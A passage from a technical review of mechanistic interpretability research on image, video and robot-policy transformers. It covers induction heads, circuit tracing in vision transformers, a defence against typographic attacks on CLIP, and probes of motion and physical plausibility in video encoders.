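| Video generator that works block by block | Yes, between blocks | Similar content, rarely identical | The next block |
| VLA that outputs movements as tokens | Yes | Exact for movement tokens | The next movement token |
| VLA with an action expert | Yes, over time | Similar movements, rarely identical | A stretch of continuous movement |

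Image generators that output codes one at a time are the most similar to language models. Robot policies that output movement tokens are also similar, but many take in only the current camera images, so they have little history in which anything could repeat.

ViT encoders are the worst match. They could still have something like a previous-token head, since position information lets a head attend to, say, the patch on the left. Under one untested hypothesis, ViTs contain "composition circuits" that resemble induction circuits. An early head would collect features from the patches around a given patch, and a later head would combine them at the center, so that several green and diagonal patches become part of a grasshopper. Some early ViT heads do attend to neighboring patches, and attention tends to spread across the whole image in later layers. That is compatible with the hypothesis, but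 no one has identified the later head. A composition circuit would also do a different job, because it would gather neighboring content without searching for an earlier match. (ViTs can compare distant content in other ways, for example to judge whether two objects are the same, as the next section describes.)

### Matching without exact repetition

Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026), in *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, showed that the circuit does not need exact repetition. They gave small transformers a list of 8 or 16 random vectors followed by a query. The query is a noisy version of one vector in the list, $e_{t_0}$, and the correct answer is a transformed version of the vector after it:

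$$\text{query} = C e_{t_0} + \text{noise}, \qquad \text{answer} = W e_{t_0+1} + \text{noise}$$

Here C sets how closely the query resembles its match, and W is a fixed matrix. The vectors are new in every example, so memorizing pairs doesn't help. They all come from the same distribution, so the model can identify the match only by comparing them with the query.

In one of the main settings, the query has a correlation of 0.69 with its match. The vectors have 16 dimensions and a length of about 1, so the query's dot product with its match averages 0.69. Its dot products with the other vectors average zero and typically have a magnitude of about 0.25. An attention head calculates its weights from dot products, so it can learn to amplify this difference and select the match even though no two vectors are equal.

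The researchers trained small models with the GPT-2 and Llama 3 architectures from scratch. The error stayed flat at first, then dropped sharply just as the best previous-token and induction scores rose from chance to nearly 1. In the two-layer models, the previous-token heads were in the first layer and the induction heads in the second. One-layer models never solved the task. Some training settings failed, but every successful model had both kinds of head, including in tests with up to 32 layers and lists of up to 1,024 vectors.

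Gonon and colleagues also partly explain why the matching becomes so precise. They studied a simplified model with a built-in previous-token head and exact matches. They proved that, under certain conditions on the data and the course of training, the weights keep growing in the direction that separates the match from the other vectors by the widest margin. This concentrates attention more and more on the match.

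The circuit also transferred to images of handwritten characters. The researchers froze everything in a trained model except its input and output layers, which they replaced and retrained. In the new task, the model saw two characters with arbitrary labels, then saw one of them again and had to give its label. The model reached 90 percent accuracy with at most a third of the computation needed to train a full model from scratch. However, each character entered the model as a single vector from a separate image network, and the repeated character was an exact copy, so the model didn't have to find a match among the patches of a picture.

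These experiments show that continuous inputs, which image and video models have, don't prevent induction heads from forming. But the researchers designed the task so that match-and-copy was the only good solution, so the results don't show that training on real images or videos produces the circuit. In a video, a model can often predict a frame well by copying the one before it, without searching for a match.

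### Learning labels from pairs of inputs

In-context learning is the ability to learn a task from examples in the input, without any change to the model's weights. Many vision-language models can do this with examples that combine pictures and text. *Dissecting Multimodal In-Context Learning* (Huang, Roth and colleagues, 2026) looked for the circuit behind this ability in two-layer transformers trained on artificial data.

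Each input contained eight labeled examples and an unlabeled query. Each example consisted of two vectors, one from each of two artificial modalities, followed by the label. The researchers trained the transformer on one modality, then added the other through a small connector, much as developers add vision to a language model. They tested it on classes it had never seen or with the labels rearranged, so it had to take the answer from the examples.

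The intact model was right 97 percent of the time. Switching off the strongest previous-token head cut accuracy to 20 percent, and switching off the strongest induction head cut it to 6 percent, about the same as random guessing among the second modality's 16 labels. This is level-three evidence that the small model depends on the circuit. The previous-token head had formed during training on the first modality and changed little afterward. Training on the second modality mainly improved the induction head's matching, which suggests that a language model could reuse its existing circuit for images.

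How a model encodes position also affects the circuit. Most current language models use rotary position embeddings, which rotate vectors by an angle that depends on the token's position. In the small transformers, both heads were less distinct with rotary embeddings than with a separate learned vector for each position, and the models with rotary embeddings needed more varied data to learn from examples. A weak attention pattern in a large model is therefore not good evidence that the circuit is absent.

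Huang and colleagues also measured attention in Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model. The strongest induction score was 0.009 in the version with 3 billion parameters and 0.011 in the version with 7 billion, while accuracy on the same task rose from 58.75 to 62.75 percent. They present this as a supplementary check, not as an explanation of the model. The scores are averaged over all tokens in ordinary prompts, many of which may have had no useful earlier match, so these low scores can't be compared with scores on repeated random sequences. Two model sizes are also too few to establish that stronger heads cause better learning.

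### Induction heads or function vectors?

Researchers first used induction heads to explain in-context learning in language models. Yin and Steinhardt found that function-vector heads, which produce a compact summary of a task such as "give the country's capital", matter more for learning tasks from a few examples. To find these heads, they shuffled the example answers in prompts so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task. They then replaced a head's output with its average output on intact prompts and measured how much this raised the probability of the correct answer.

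They then switched off heads in 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. When testing induction heads, they left the top function-vector heads on, and vice versa, because some heads score highly on both measures. In models with more than a billion parameters, switching off induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as switching off random heads. Switching off function-vector heads reduced it substantially.

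The disagreement with Olsson and colleagues arises largely because the studies measured different things. Olsson and colleagues compared how well a model predicts the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. On that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in most of the models, though the gap narrowed as models grew. Many function-vector heads began as induction heads earlier in training.

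An image model that learns tasks from examples might therefore depend on function vectors, and a search for induction heads alone would miss them. *Finding Visual Task Vectors* (Hojel, Bai and colleagues, 2024) reports similar vectors in MAE-VQGAN, a transformer that fills in missing parts of pictures. The user gives the model a two-by-two grid with an example input, its output, a new input and a blank. If the example turns a gray photograph into a colored one, the model should fill the blank with a colored version of the new photograph.

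Hojel and colleagues ran the model on many examples of each task and averaged the output of every attention head. They then gave it a new image without any example and replaced some of the heads' outputs with the averages. There were too many combinations of heads and positions to try all of them, so they used a search algorithm that learned from ten images which replacements worked best.

| Condition | Outlining objects (overlap, higher is better) | Coloring (error, lower is better) |
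|---|---|---|
| Original model with one example | 0.338 | 0.618 |
| No example, averages at random positions | 0.170 | 3.025 |
| No example, averages at selected positions | 0.353 | 0.453 |

The selected averages could replace the example. This is level-three evidence that the heads' outputs carry information about the task. The improvement over the original model is less meaningful, because the averages and the search drew on many examples, whereas the original model was given only one. The task information was more spread out than in language models, where researchers usually look for it at the last token of the prompt. In MAE-VQGAN, replacing outputs in both the encoder and the decoder generally worked best, and the decoder mattered more than the encoder.

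Hojel and colleagues tested the task vectors, but not how the model derives them from an example. Earlier layers might do this by matching parts of the example input with parts of its output.

### World models that learn from context

An induction-like step would also be useful in a world model. When an agent returns to a corridor and turns left, the model could find the earlier time the agent turned left there and predict the view that followed. In *Context and Diversity Matter*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether world models improve with such experience. They trained a model called L2World on 320 million frames from computer-generated mazes and measured how closely the model predicted the next frame, in decibels (higher is better).

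| Training data | Test mazes | After 1 frame | After 1,000 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 mazes | New | 16.37 | 24.66 |
| 128 mazes | New | 17.54 | 21.54 |
| 128 mazes | Seen in training | 18.54 | 25.65 |

The 8.3-decibel increase in the first row corresponds to roughly 85 percent less squared error. A model can use the context to recognize which familiar environment it is in or to learn the layout of a new one. The version trained on 128 mazes improved much more in mazes it knew than in new ones, which suggests that it relied on recognition. The version trained on 32,000 mazes did equally well in both, which suggests that it was learning the layout. Shuffling some of the earlier images while leaving the actions in place also harmed this version's predictions more than those of the version trained on 128 mazes.

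All of this evidence is behavioral. Wang and colleagues did not test individual heads, and L2World does not use ordinary attention. When making predictions, it updates a running memory instead of comparing each frame with all earlier ones, so the standard induction score would need adapting. Its mechanism may also be different. Gonon and colleagues found that several recurrent and other non-attention models did much worse than transformers at match-and-copy, even with 30 times more training steps, but they did not test L2World's type of layer.

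### Attention patterns in video generators

Some video generators produce a clip block by block, attending to the blocks they have already made. *HeadCast* (Shen, Su and colleagues, 2026) identifies four types of attention head in such models. Sink heads attend mainly to the first block, and "dummy" heads mainly to the block being generated. Spatial heads attend to nearby positions in the picture across all frames, while global heads use the whole history.

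To classify a head, the researchers calculated its output with the full history and again with only part of it. For example, if using only the first block gave nearly the same output, they called the head a sink head. They called heads that failed all the tests for restricted attention global heads. More than 90 percent of heads kept the same type between two points in a clip.

HeadCast was designed to save computation by removing history that a head doesn't use. In the generator Self-Forcing, an earlier method that limits more heads to the current block changed the video more. Its output had a similarity to the original of 18.23 decibels, compared with 25.64 for HeadCast. Some heads evidently need the earlier frames, but the result doesn't show what they use them for.

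The global heads could include induction heads, which must be able to attend to any part of the history, but they could also include heads that average the whole history. The classification does not separate the two. Spatial heads can be even more misleading, because when the camera is still, the same place in an earlier frame usually shows the same object. A head that attends purely by position then appears to match content. If a ball moves from left to right, a spatial head at the ball's new position attends to the right side of the earlier frames, where there was no ball, while a head that matches content would attend to the ball's earlier positions. To be an induction head, it would have to attend to what came after the match and copy it.

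Even in the repeated-sequence test, a head can score well by relying only on position. If a 50-token sequence is repeated once, a head that always attends 49 tokens back would get a perfect score. Researchers can rule this out by varying the length of the sequence.

### The test that is missing

A limited literature search found no study that ran the repeated-sequence test on a large autoregressive image or action model, so whether these models have induction heads appears to be untested. The search did not specifically cover video models.

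The nearest result for a robot policy comes from *Mechanistic Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Models via Few-Shot Demonstrations* (2025), which examines the VLA π0.5. The researchers recorded each attention head's activations during a few demonstrations, matched each moment to others with similar activations, and checked whether the robot's movements were similar too. They used the heads with the closest match between activations and movements to adapt the policy to new tasks. This shows that some heads' activations group situations by the movement they require. But it is not evidence that the policy searches its own history, because the researchers searched for similar moments themselves.

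The language test would need little change for an image generator that outputs codes one at a time. A researcher could feed it a random list of codes twice and measure each head's induction score. For a video generator, the researcher could show a random series of short scenes twice, moving objects between the two showings to separate matching by content from matching by position. In both cases, the researcher would also have to switch off the highest-scoring heads and check that this makes the model worse at continuing the repeat than switching off random heads does.

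## Can circuits be traced in image models as they are in language models?

A circuit is a small part of a network that performs one task, such as the pair of attention heads that continues a repeated pattern. In language models, researchers can search for circuits automatically by cutting connections and checking whether the model still gives the right answer. The same search works on image transformers, but researchers had to find new ways to corrupt the input and to handle hundreds of patches at once. So far, researchers using this search have not found a specific circuit that image and language models share.

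### Removing connections one at a time

The search treats the model as a graph whose nodes are the attention heads and MLPs. An edge connects each node to every later node that receives its output through the residual stream. A researcher can therefore change what one head sends to one later MLP without changing what it sends anywhere else.

This requires two inputs: a clean one that contains the evidence for the task, and a corrupted one that lacks it. Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, write the input to node v as

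$$\mathrm{in}_v=\sum_{u}\Big(i_{uv}\,r_u(x)+(1-i_{uv})\,r_u(\tilde x)\Big)$$

where $r_u(x)$ is the output of an earlier node u on the clean input, $r_u(\tilde x)$ is its output on the corrupted one, and $i_{uv}$ is 1 if the edge belongs to the circuit and 0 if it does not. The search starts with every edge at 1. It sets one edge to 0, measures how much the score for the correct answer suffers, and restores the edge only if the damage exceeds a threshold. After it has tried the edges in turn, those still at 1 form the circuit. The circuit is faithful if the model performs the task about as well as before.

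The ACDC procedure comes from work on language models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) also describes methods that need less computation, such as EAP and EAP-IG, which use gradients to estimate each edge's effect instead of testing the edges one at a time.

A ViT with 12 layers of 12 heads has about 11,600 edges if every head receives its input separately. Żukowska and colleagues had all the heads in each layer share one input node, which cut the number of edges to about 2,000 and made it practical to test them all.

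### Corrupting a picture

Swapping "Paris" for "Rome" in a sentence can change the correct answer and little else. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends such swaps. It gives tentative evidence that some other corruptions make models behave abnormally, which could make patching results unreliable.

Editing a picture to trace a circuit is harder than swapping a word in a sentence, because an object usually covers many patches and the edited picture still has to look like something the model might have seen in training. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) adds enough random noise to every image token to reduce accuracy to chance. This destroys the background along with the object and gives the model a very unusual input. *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (2024) replaces the whole picture with a related one, such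 as a picture of a puppy with one of a goat. Both pictures are natural, but they may also differ in lighting, pose and background, so a circuit edge can seem important for reasons unrelated to the animal.

Żukowska and colleagues used photographs in which software had replaced the object with plausible background. Because the rest of the scene stays the same, an edge that carries only background information has nearly the same value for the original and edited photographs, and the search removes it.

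Because of this choice, the circuits should describe how the model processes the object, but they will miss cases where it recognizes the object by its surroundings. The edges outside the circuit still carry information about the background, so even a faithful circuit may not be enough on its own to recognize the object.

### How small and how stable are the circuits?

Żukowska and colleagues searched for circuits in a ViT-B classifier and in OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, using 128 images per class. In ViT-B, circuits with fewer than 10 percent of the edges, or about 200 by the count above, kept nearly perfect accuracy on their class. Circuits from EAP-IG had to be roughly ten times larger to match the accuracy of those from the full search. EAP did little better than removing edges at random. In OpenCLIP, related classes had similar circuits. The circuit for Pembroke corgis overlapped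 most with those for other dogs, and the circuit for revolvers overlapped most with those for rifles.

Repeating the search with different photographs of the same class gave somewhat different circuits. Their overlap, measured as shared edges divided by all edges in either circuit, was 0.6 to 0.8, which means that two circuits of equal size would share 75 to 89 percent of their edges. Edges that start at attention heads varied the most. Using more photographs made the circuits more consistent. Żukowska and colleagues suggest that the model has several overlapping ways to recognize a class, so a search may find any of them.

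Language circuits have the same problem, and one remedy works for both. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) run the search 1,000 times, each time leaving out a random selection of the examples, and keep only the components selected nearly every time. With their usual settings for images, they can guarantee with 99.9 percent confidence that adding, removing or replacing one example would not change the selection.

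In GPT-2 Small, this reduced a circuit that identifies which person in a sentence receives something from 30 to 12.9 percent of the edges, with no loss of accuracy. In ResNet-101, a convolutional image classifier, the circuits shrank from 70 to 33.6 percent of the channels, and accuracy rose from 83 to 95 percent.

The accuracy figures for images call for caution because the researchers tested each circuit only on pictures of its own class. A circuit that labeled every image "crocodile" would score 100 percent on crocodiles. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that classifiers find hard, the full ResNet-101 classified 7 percent of images correctly, while the circuits classified 94 percent correctly. Some of that improvement probably comes from a bias toward the circuit's own class. Żukowska and colleagues also report accuracy only on the target class, but their comparison with random edges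 shows that removing most of a model doesn't produce such scores by itself.

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a ViT on blurred photographs, which raised its accuracy on new blurred photographs from 64.9 to 75.3 percent. The correct class then tended to become the top prediction at an earlier layer, but the similarity between SAE activations for sharp and blurred versions of the same picture hardly changed. They did not trace circuits, so their results don't show whether fine-tuning changed the connections between features.

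### Blocking an attack

CLIP models can mistake a picture of a dog for an orange if someone writes "orange" on it. To find the circuit behind these typographic attacks, Żukowska and colleagues used the picture with the word as the clean input and the original picture as the corrupted one, the reverse of the usual setup. The search therefore kept the edges that carry the effect of the word.

For each component in the circuit, they averaged the difference between its normalized activations with and without the text. This gave a direction v for each patch. They then removed part of the activation h along that direction:

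$$h' = h-\alpha\,\max(0,c)\,v$$

Here c is how far h extends along v, and α is the strength of the edit. The edit does not change activations that point away from v.

When one large word was placed on the picture, OpenCLIP answered with that word for 39.1 percent of images before the edit and 2.8 percent after it. Accuracy on the attacked pictures rose from 34.7 to 50.0 percent, while accuracy on ordinary pictures fell only from 57.0 to 55.8 percent. Text around the border was harder to counter, and blocking it reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures from 57.1 to 49.9 percent. These figures are averages over 13 words that the researchers chose because they worked well as attacks. The researchers also set α to stop about 90 percent of successful attacks, so the small loss of accuracy is the more informative result.

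The same edit suppressed the attack much less when applied to random edges, and sometimes made the attack more successful when applied to edges outside the circuit. This is level-three evidence that the search found parts of the model that matter to the attack. However, the edit changes the output of the component at the start of an edge, so it tests the choice of components better than the choice of connections.

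In a second experiment, Żukowska and colleagues tested OpenCLIP on matching harmless pictures to captions, some of which had been altered to mention weapons or other dangers. Steering with the circuits for three kinds of gun reduced how often the model matched a picture to an altered caption from 11.68 percent to about 5 percent. Steering with random edges, as a control, reduced it to about 9 percent, so roughly 40 percent of the improvement did not depend on finding the right circuit.

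### Tracing features across layers

An edge between an attention head and an MLP shows where information goes, but not what the information is. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) therefore uses SAE features as the nodes. The researchers trained an SAE on the residual stream at every layer of a ViT classifier, CLIP and DINOv2, then linked features in neighboring layers without modeling the heads and MLPs in between.

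They estimate the importance of the link from feature u to a later feature d as

$$I(u\to d)=\frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\,(u-u')$$

where m is the score for the class and u′ is the feature's median activation. The estimate multiplies the change in u by its effect on d and by the effect of d on the score. The search starts with the most important features in the last layer and works backward, each time choosing the features with the strongest links to those already selected.

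A similar method from language model research worked less well on images until researchers changed it. The table shows how much of the class score each version of the circuit preserved, averaged across circuit sizes.

| How the researchers chose the features | ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
| By total effect, as in language models | 64.9% | 58.9% | 50.7% |
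| By links to features already selected | 74.2% | 64.1% | 52.2% |
| The same, with corrected gradients | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |

Most of the improvement came from correcting the gradients, which are noisy in ViTs. The evidence for the links between features is weaker. Removing the circuit's features at one layer reduced the activations of its later features by about 54 percent on average, but doing the same in random circuits reduced them by 31 to 36 percent.

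The researchers labeled about 6,600 features by hand. Features in early layers mostly responded to colors, lines and other details within a patch. One detected L-shaped corners, but only when the corner fell neatly within the patch grid. Features in later layers responded to parts of objects and whole objects. For a picture of a Granny Smith apple, the circuit in layers 0 to 5 consisted mainly of features for green. A feature for round shapes appeared in layer 6, one for round fruits in layer 8 and one for Granny Smiths in layer 9.

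Another circuit detected curves. Color-contrast features fed into a line detector, and line detectors fed into curve detectors. Researchers had earlier found the same sequence in the convolutional network InceptionV1, so two very different architectures learned similar circuits.

The debiasing test used seven ImageNet classes with known misleading cues. For example, many photographs of freight cars include graffiti, and classifiers learn to rely on it. For each class, the researchers traced the circuit for one picture, picked out the misleading feature by eye and switched it off throughout the class. The model's score for telling pictures of the real object from pictures with only the misleading cue rose from 0.854 to 0.904, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A method that examines the whole training set reached 0.917. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 84.9 to 84.8 percent.

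Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, adapted another tool from language models, the cross-layer transcoder. It resembles an SAE, but it learns to imitate what the MLPs compute instead of reconstructing an activation. They used it on a CLIP model that tended to misclassify waterbirds photographed on land. Switching off features that appeared in the circuit for only one type of background raised accuracy on these pictures from 48 to 71 percent and lowered accuracy on land birds from 98 to 95 percent. Switching off random active features lowered accuracy on the waterbird pictures to 22 percent.

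Both methods combine each feature's activity or links across all patches, because a graph with 196 copies of every feature would be unreadable. This hides which patch sent information to which. An induction circuit is defined by how information moves between tokens, so these graphs could not reveal one.

### Judging whether two objects are the same

In *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) studied a task that depends on such movement. They fine-tuned ViTs to judge whether two small objects had the same shape and color. Each object fitted within one patch or a block of four, so the researchers could treat it much like a word. A harder version showed two pairs of objects and asked whether the pairs had the same relation (both matched or both differed).

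CLIP handled the task in two stages. In the perceptual stage, which occupied the first half of the network, most heads moved information between patches of the same object. In the relational stage that followed, the heads mostly connected each object to the other object or to the background. In the harder version of the task, attention within each pair peaked before attention between the pairs, the order the task requires.

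The researchers used three interventions to test what these stages do. First, they found separate parts of the activation space for shape and color, and replaced one object's color representation with one from another picture. In the early layers, if this made the two objects match, the model's answer changed to "same". From layer 5 onward, the swap did no better than chance.

In the next test, both objects had the same artificial color. The model's comparison usually worked when that color was the sum of two real colors, was less reliable when it was a blend, and failed when it was a random vector. The comparison therefore doesn't depend on memorizing particular objects, but it isn't fully abstract.

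The third intervention used the harder task. From layer 5 to the end of the network, a probe could read whether a pair matched. Adding the probe's "different" direction to a matching pair's representation reliably changed the model's final answer when done at layer 5, but not at later layers. As in the shape-counting model, the information remained readable in layers where the model no longer used it.

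The results depended on how the model was pretrained:

| Pretraining | Images | Two stages? | Two objects | Two objects, realistic scenes | Two pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 400 million | Yes | 99.3% | 93.9% | 98.3% |
| DINOv2 | 142 million | Yes | 99.5% | 48.0% | 98.2% |
| ImageNet classification | 14.2 million | Roughly | 97.5% | 53.0% | 89.3% |
| MAE (filling in hidden patches) | 1.28 million | No | 98.0% | 52.4% | 93.4% |
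| DINO | 1.28 million | No | 95.6% | 50.9% | 87.7% |
| None | – | No | 80.5% | 49.9% | 50.1% |

Lepori and colleagues suggest that the amount of pretraining data matters more than the type of training, but the two vary together here. The stages are neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance. MAE did well on both tasks without them, and DINOv2 showed them on the realistic scenes but performed at chance there.

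However, training a model to have the stages can improve its accuracy. On the task with two pairs, a ViT without pretraining stayed near 50 percent when the researchers rewarded it only for separating shape from color or only for attending in the right order, but it reached 94.1 percent with both rewards. Lepori and colleagues left finding the exact heads and MLPs to future work, so they established a sequence of steps but not a complete circuit.

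### The same task as text and as an image

*Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct search for a shared circuit. It gave three vision-language models five tasks, each in a text form and an image form. For example, a model had to count the bananas in a written list or in a picture. The researchers used gradients to estimate which attention heads and MLP neurons mattered at each position and kept the smallest set that preserved more than 80 percent of the model's performance.

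On average, the text and image circuits shared only 18 percent of their components. The overlap was almost zero in the part that processes the list or picture, 12 percent in the part that processes the question, and 38 percent at the last token, where the model produces its answer. These figures are adjusted for the overlap expected by chance.

Different components can still perform the same function. When Nikankin and colleagues replaced the question or answer part of one circuit with its counterpart from the other, the circuit still worked well. When they replaced the part that processes the list or picture, the circuit worked no better than it did with random components.

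Timing seems to explain part of the difference. Image tokens come to resemble the matching text tokens only in later layers, after much of their information has moved to other tokens. Copying their late vectors back into earlier layers raised accuracy on the image tasks by 4.6 percentage points on average, about a third of the gap between images and text. This gain may be inflated because the best layers were chosen for each case. The same treatment usually helped text less, so the extra processing alone probably doesn't explain the gain on images.

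These shared functions belong to the language model inside a vision-language model and begin after it has processed the picture, so they are not evidence that a separate image encoder contains language circuits. The curve circuit is the clearest case of a specific circuit recurring across architectures, but both networks that have it are image classifiers.

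## How do video encoders represent motion and physical plausibility?

Video encoders take in several frames at once, so they can represent things that no single frame shows, such as which way an object is moving or whether an event breaks the laws of physics. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) looked for both inside V-JEPA 2, which learns by predicting vectors, and VideoMAE-v2, which learns by filling in missing pixels. The paper concludes that these models do not store physical quantities in the compact, reusable form used by a physics engine, the software that calculates how objects move in a video game. It has strong evidence about where physical information becomes readable, but weaker evidence about the form that information takes.

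### A jump a third of the way through

The plausibility test uses IntPhys, which contains matched pairs of computer-generated clips, one physically possible and one impossible. In the impossible version, an object might vanish, turn from a cube into a cone or abruptly reverse its path. The two versions differ at a single moment, so colors and textures do little to distinguish them. At every layer, Joseph and colleagues averaged the residual stream over all tokens and trained a linear probe to tell possible clips from impossible ones.

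In all three sizes of V-JEPA 2, accuracy stayed near 50 percent in the early layers. It then jumped to about 85 to 95 percent roughly a third of the way through the network, in a region named the Physics Emergence Zone. Accuracy peaked in the middle third and fell again toward the output. The largest VideoMAE-v2 model showed a similar transition, but the smaller ones did not show it reliably.

The jump seems specific to tasks that depend on how a whole clip unfolds. A probe for detecting shuffled frames showed it, but probes for counting objects, classifying ImageNet pictures and recognizing everyday actions did not, so depth alone does not explain it. Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) found the same jump at intermediate depth in V-JEPA 2 Large and VideoMAE-Large in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, a study mainly of video generators.

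The size of the jump depends on the benchmark. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev, 2026) used IntPhys2, a newer and harder set of possible and impossible events. Linear probes reached 57.9 percent accuracy on a giant V-JEPA 2 model and 49.2 percent on a giant VideoMAE-v2, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Probes on the same V-JEPA 2 model were about 98 percent accurate at identifying which of four color and brightness treatments a clip had received. High accuracy on IntPhys is therefore not evidence of a general ability to recognize impossible events.

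### Speed, direction and acceleration

To find out which physical quantities the encoders represent, Joseph and colleagues rendered 392 clips of a ball rolling across a floor, seen from above. The clips cover eight directions, seven speeds and seven starting positions, and each lasts two-thirds of a second.

Probes could read the ball's speed from the earliest layers, but could not read its direction reliably until the emergence zone. In V-JEPA 2 Large, which has 24 layers, the change came between layers 7 and 8. Earlier layers contain some information about direction, but its form depends on where the ball is in the frame. In those layers, probes on single patches did poorly, and probes trained on one half of the frame did not work well on the other. Both worked much better after the transition, where the model represents direction in a form that does not depend on the ball's position. The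 same transition appeared in videos with several colliding objects, although the probes' scores were far lower.

The researchers also report that probes can read acceleration as early in the model as velocity, and infer that the model does not calculate acceleration from velocity. Their clips cannot establish this, because the ball in the acceleration clips always starts at rest and accelerates at a constant rate a for the same time T. Its average speed is therefore always aT/2, which is proportional to its acceleration. For example, an acceleration of 6 meters per second squared always gives an average speed of 2 meters per second. A probe could therefore predict acceleration perfectly by reading average speed. Varying the ball's initial speed would remove this fixed relationship.

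### Does the model use direction to judge plausibility?

Direction and plausibility become readable at the same depth, so the model might use one to compute the other. To test this, Joseph and colleagues compared the subspaces used by the direction probes and the plausibility probes. In the middle layers of V-JEPA 2 Large, the average angle between the two subspaces was about 69 to 75 degrees, compared with 80 to 83 degrees for speed and plausibility.

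These angles should be compared with those expected by chance. A random subspace with k of a model's d dimensions contains, on average, k/d of any vector's squared length. At layer 8, the probes for motion direction covered 136 of 1,024 dimensions, so the expected overlap with plausibility is 13.3 percent. The measured overlap was 12.9 percent, which corresponds to an angle of 69 degrees. The two subspaces therefore overlap no more than random ones would. Motion direction appears closer to plausibility than speed does only because its subspace is larger.

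This is good evidence that the probes rely on different features, but not that the model lacks anything like a physics engine. A ball rolling left is as plausible as one rolling right, so a physics engine's estimate of plausibility should also be independent of direction. The engine would use direction as an input and store the plausibility estimate separately. A better test would change the model's representation of direction partway through a clip and check whether the model then represents the clip as impossible.

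Joseph and colleagues also looked for a shared mechanism. In the emergence zone, some attention heads attend mainly to tokens nearby in space and time. The researchers blocked attention to nearby tokens in those layers of V-JEPA 2 Large and measured how well probes still worked. (A clip has eight time steps of two frames each.)

| Attention blocked | Direction (R²) | Plausibility | ImageNet classification |
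|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3% | 33.7% |
| Within 7 patches | 0.93 | 62.2% | 33.5% |
| Within 3 time steps | 0.83 | 51.9% | 30.3% |
| 3 patches and 1 time step combined | 0.14 | 61.7% | 33.1% |

Blocking local attention badly damaged at least one of the video tasks in every row, while ImageNet accuracy hardly changed. The two video tasks seem to depend on local attention in different ways. Blocking three time steps reduced plausibility almost to chance but left direction fairly readable, while the combined block nearly eliminated direction and did less harm to plausibility. Blocking only three patches or only one time step left direction at 0.95 and 0.94, respectively, so the model can apparently get direction from either nearby patches or nearby time steps.

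The blocked attention is also only loosely "local", since everything within three time steps of the average token is more than half of the clip. With the widest block, ImageNet accuracy also fell, to 11.2 percent. Joseph and colleagues do not report the effect of blocking an equal amount of distant attention, or of blocking local attention at other depths, so the results do not show that local attention in this zone is special.

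### A ring of preferred directions

A single number is a poor way to represent an angle, because 359 degrees and 1 degree are almost the same direction. Two numbers, the angle's cosine and sine, avoid the problem by placing every direction on a circle. To see whether V-JEPA 2 does something similar, the researchers modeled the activation y of each MLP unit as

$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_c\cos\theta + \beta_s\sin\theta$$

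where θ is the ball's direction. The fitted curve peaks at the unit's preferred direction. If $\beta_c$ and $\beta_s$ are both 1, for example, the unit is most active for motion at 45 degrees and least active for motion at 225 degrees.

At layer 8, this curve fit most units well on held-out clips, and the units' preferred directions covered the whole circle. Layer 0 had no such organization, and no ring for speed appeared at any depth examined. Neuroscientists have described a similar arrangement in the part of the primate brain that processes motion. Rings also occur in language models, such as the loop of weekdays in Llama 3.1 8B.

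### Counting dimensions with repeated probes

A ring fits in two dimensions, but Joseph and colleagues argue that direction takes up many more. They trained a probe for direction, removed everything in the activations that lay along the probe's weights, and trained another probe on what was left. They repeated this until the probes failed. If $X_k$ holds the activations at round k, one per row, and the columns of $Q_k$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning that round's probe weights, each removal is

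$$X_{k+1} = X_k - X_kQ_kQ_k^{\top}$$

By this count, plausibility has about 20 dimensions in the emergence zone. Direction has 40 to 50 there and up to 80 near the output. These numbers depend on the cutoff for deciding that a probe has failed. With a lower cutoff, the same paper reports 136 dimensions for direction at layer 8.

A more serious problem is that later probes can succeed even if the variable occupies only one dimension. Suppose neuron 1 contains z + n and neuron 2 contains n, where z is the variable of interest, n is unrelated to it, and both have a variance of 1. Here z occupies one dimension because it affects only neuron 1. The first probe can recover z exactly by subtracting neuron 2 from neuron 1. Removing the direction it used, (1, −1), leaves only the sum of the neurons, z + 2n. A second probe can still predict z from that sum with an R² of 0.2, so the method counts at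 least two dimensions.

*LEACE* (2023) proves that a linear regression cannot predict anything about a variable from activations that have no covariance with it. Removing as many dimensions as the variable has numbers is enough to achieve this, and direction has two, its sine and cosine. In a test on the language model BERT, repeated probing removed 360 dimensions without fully hiding each word's part of speech, while the method in *LEACE* needed to remove only 17. *Iterative Erasure Counts Depend on the Choice of Coordinates* (2026) argues that such counts cannot measure a concept's true dimension, and cites research on video world models as an example of overinterpreting them. The figure of 40 to 50 shows that many different weighted sums of the activations predict direction to some extent, but not how many dimensions the model uses for it.

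SAEs offer another way to divide up these activations, but work applying them to V-JEPA 2 is still early. Tjitrahardja (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Egocentric State-Change Features in Frozen V-JEPA Representations*, trained one on activations from first-person videos of people handling objects. Of the ten features most associated with the moment an object starts to change, five had a recognizable theme, such as a hand shifting its grip. The study labeled each feature from five clips and did not intervene on any of the features, so this is level-one evidence.

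### Steering the direction of motion

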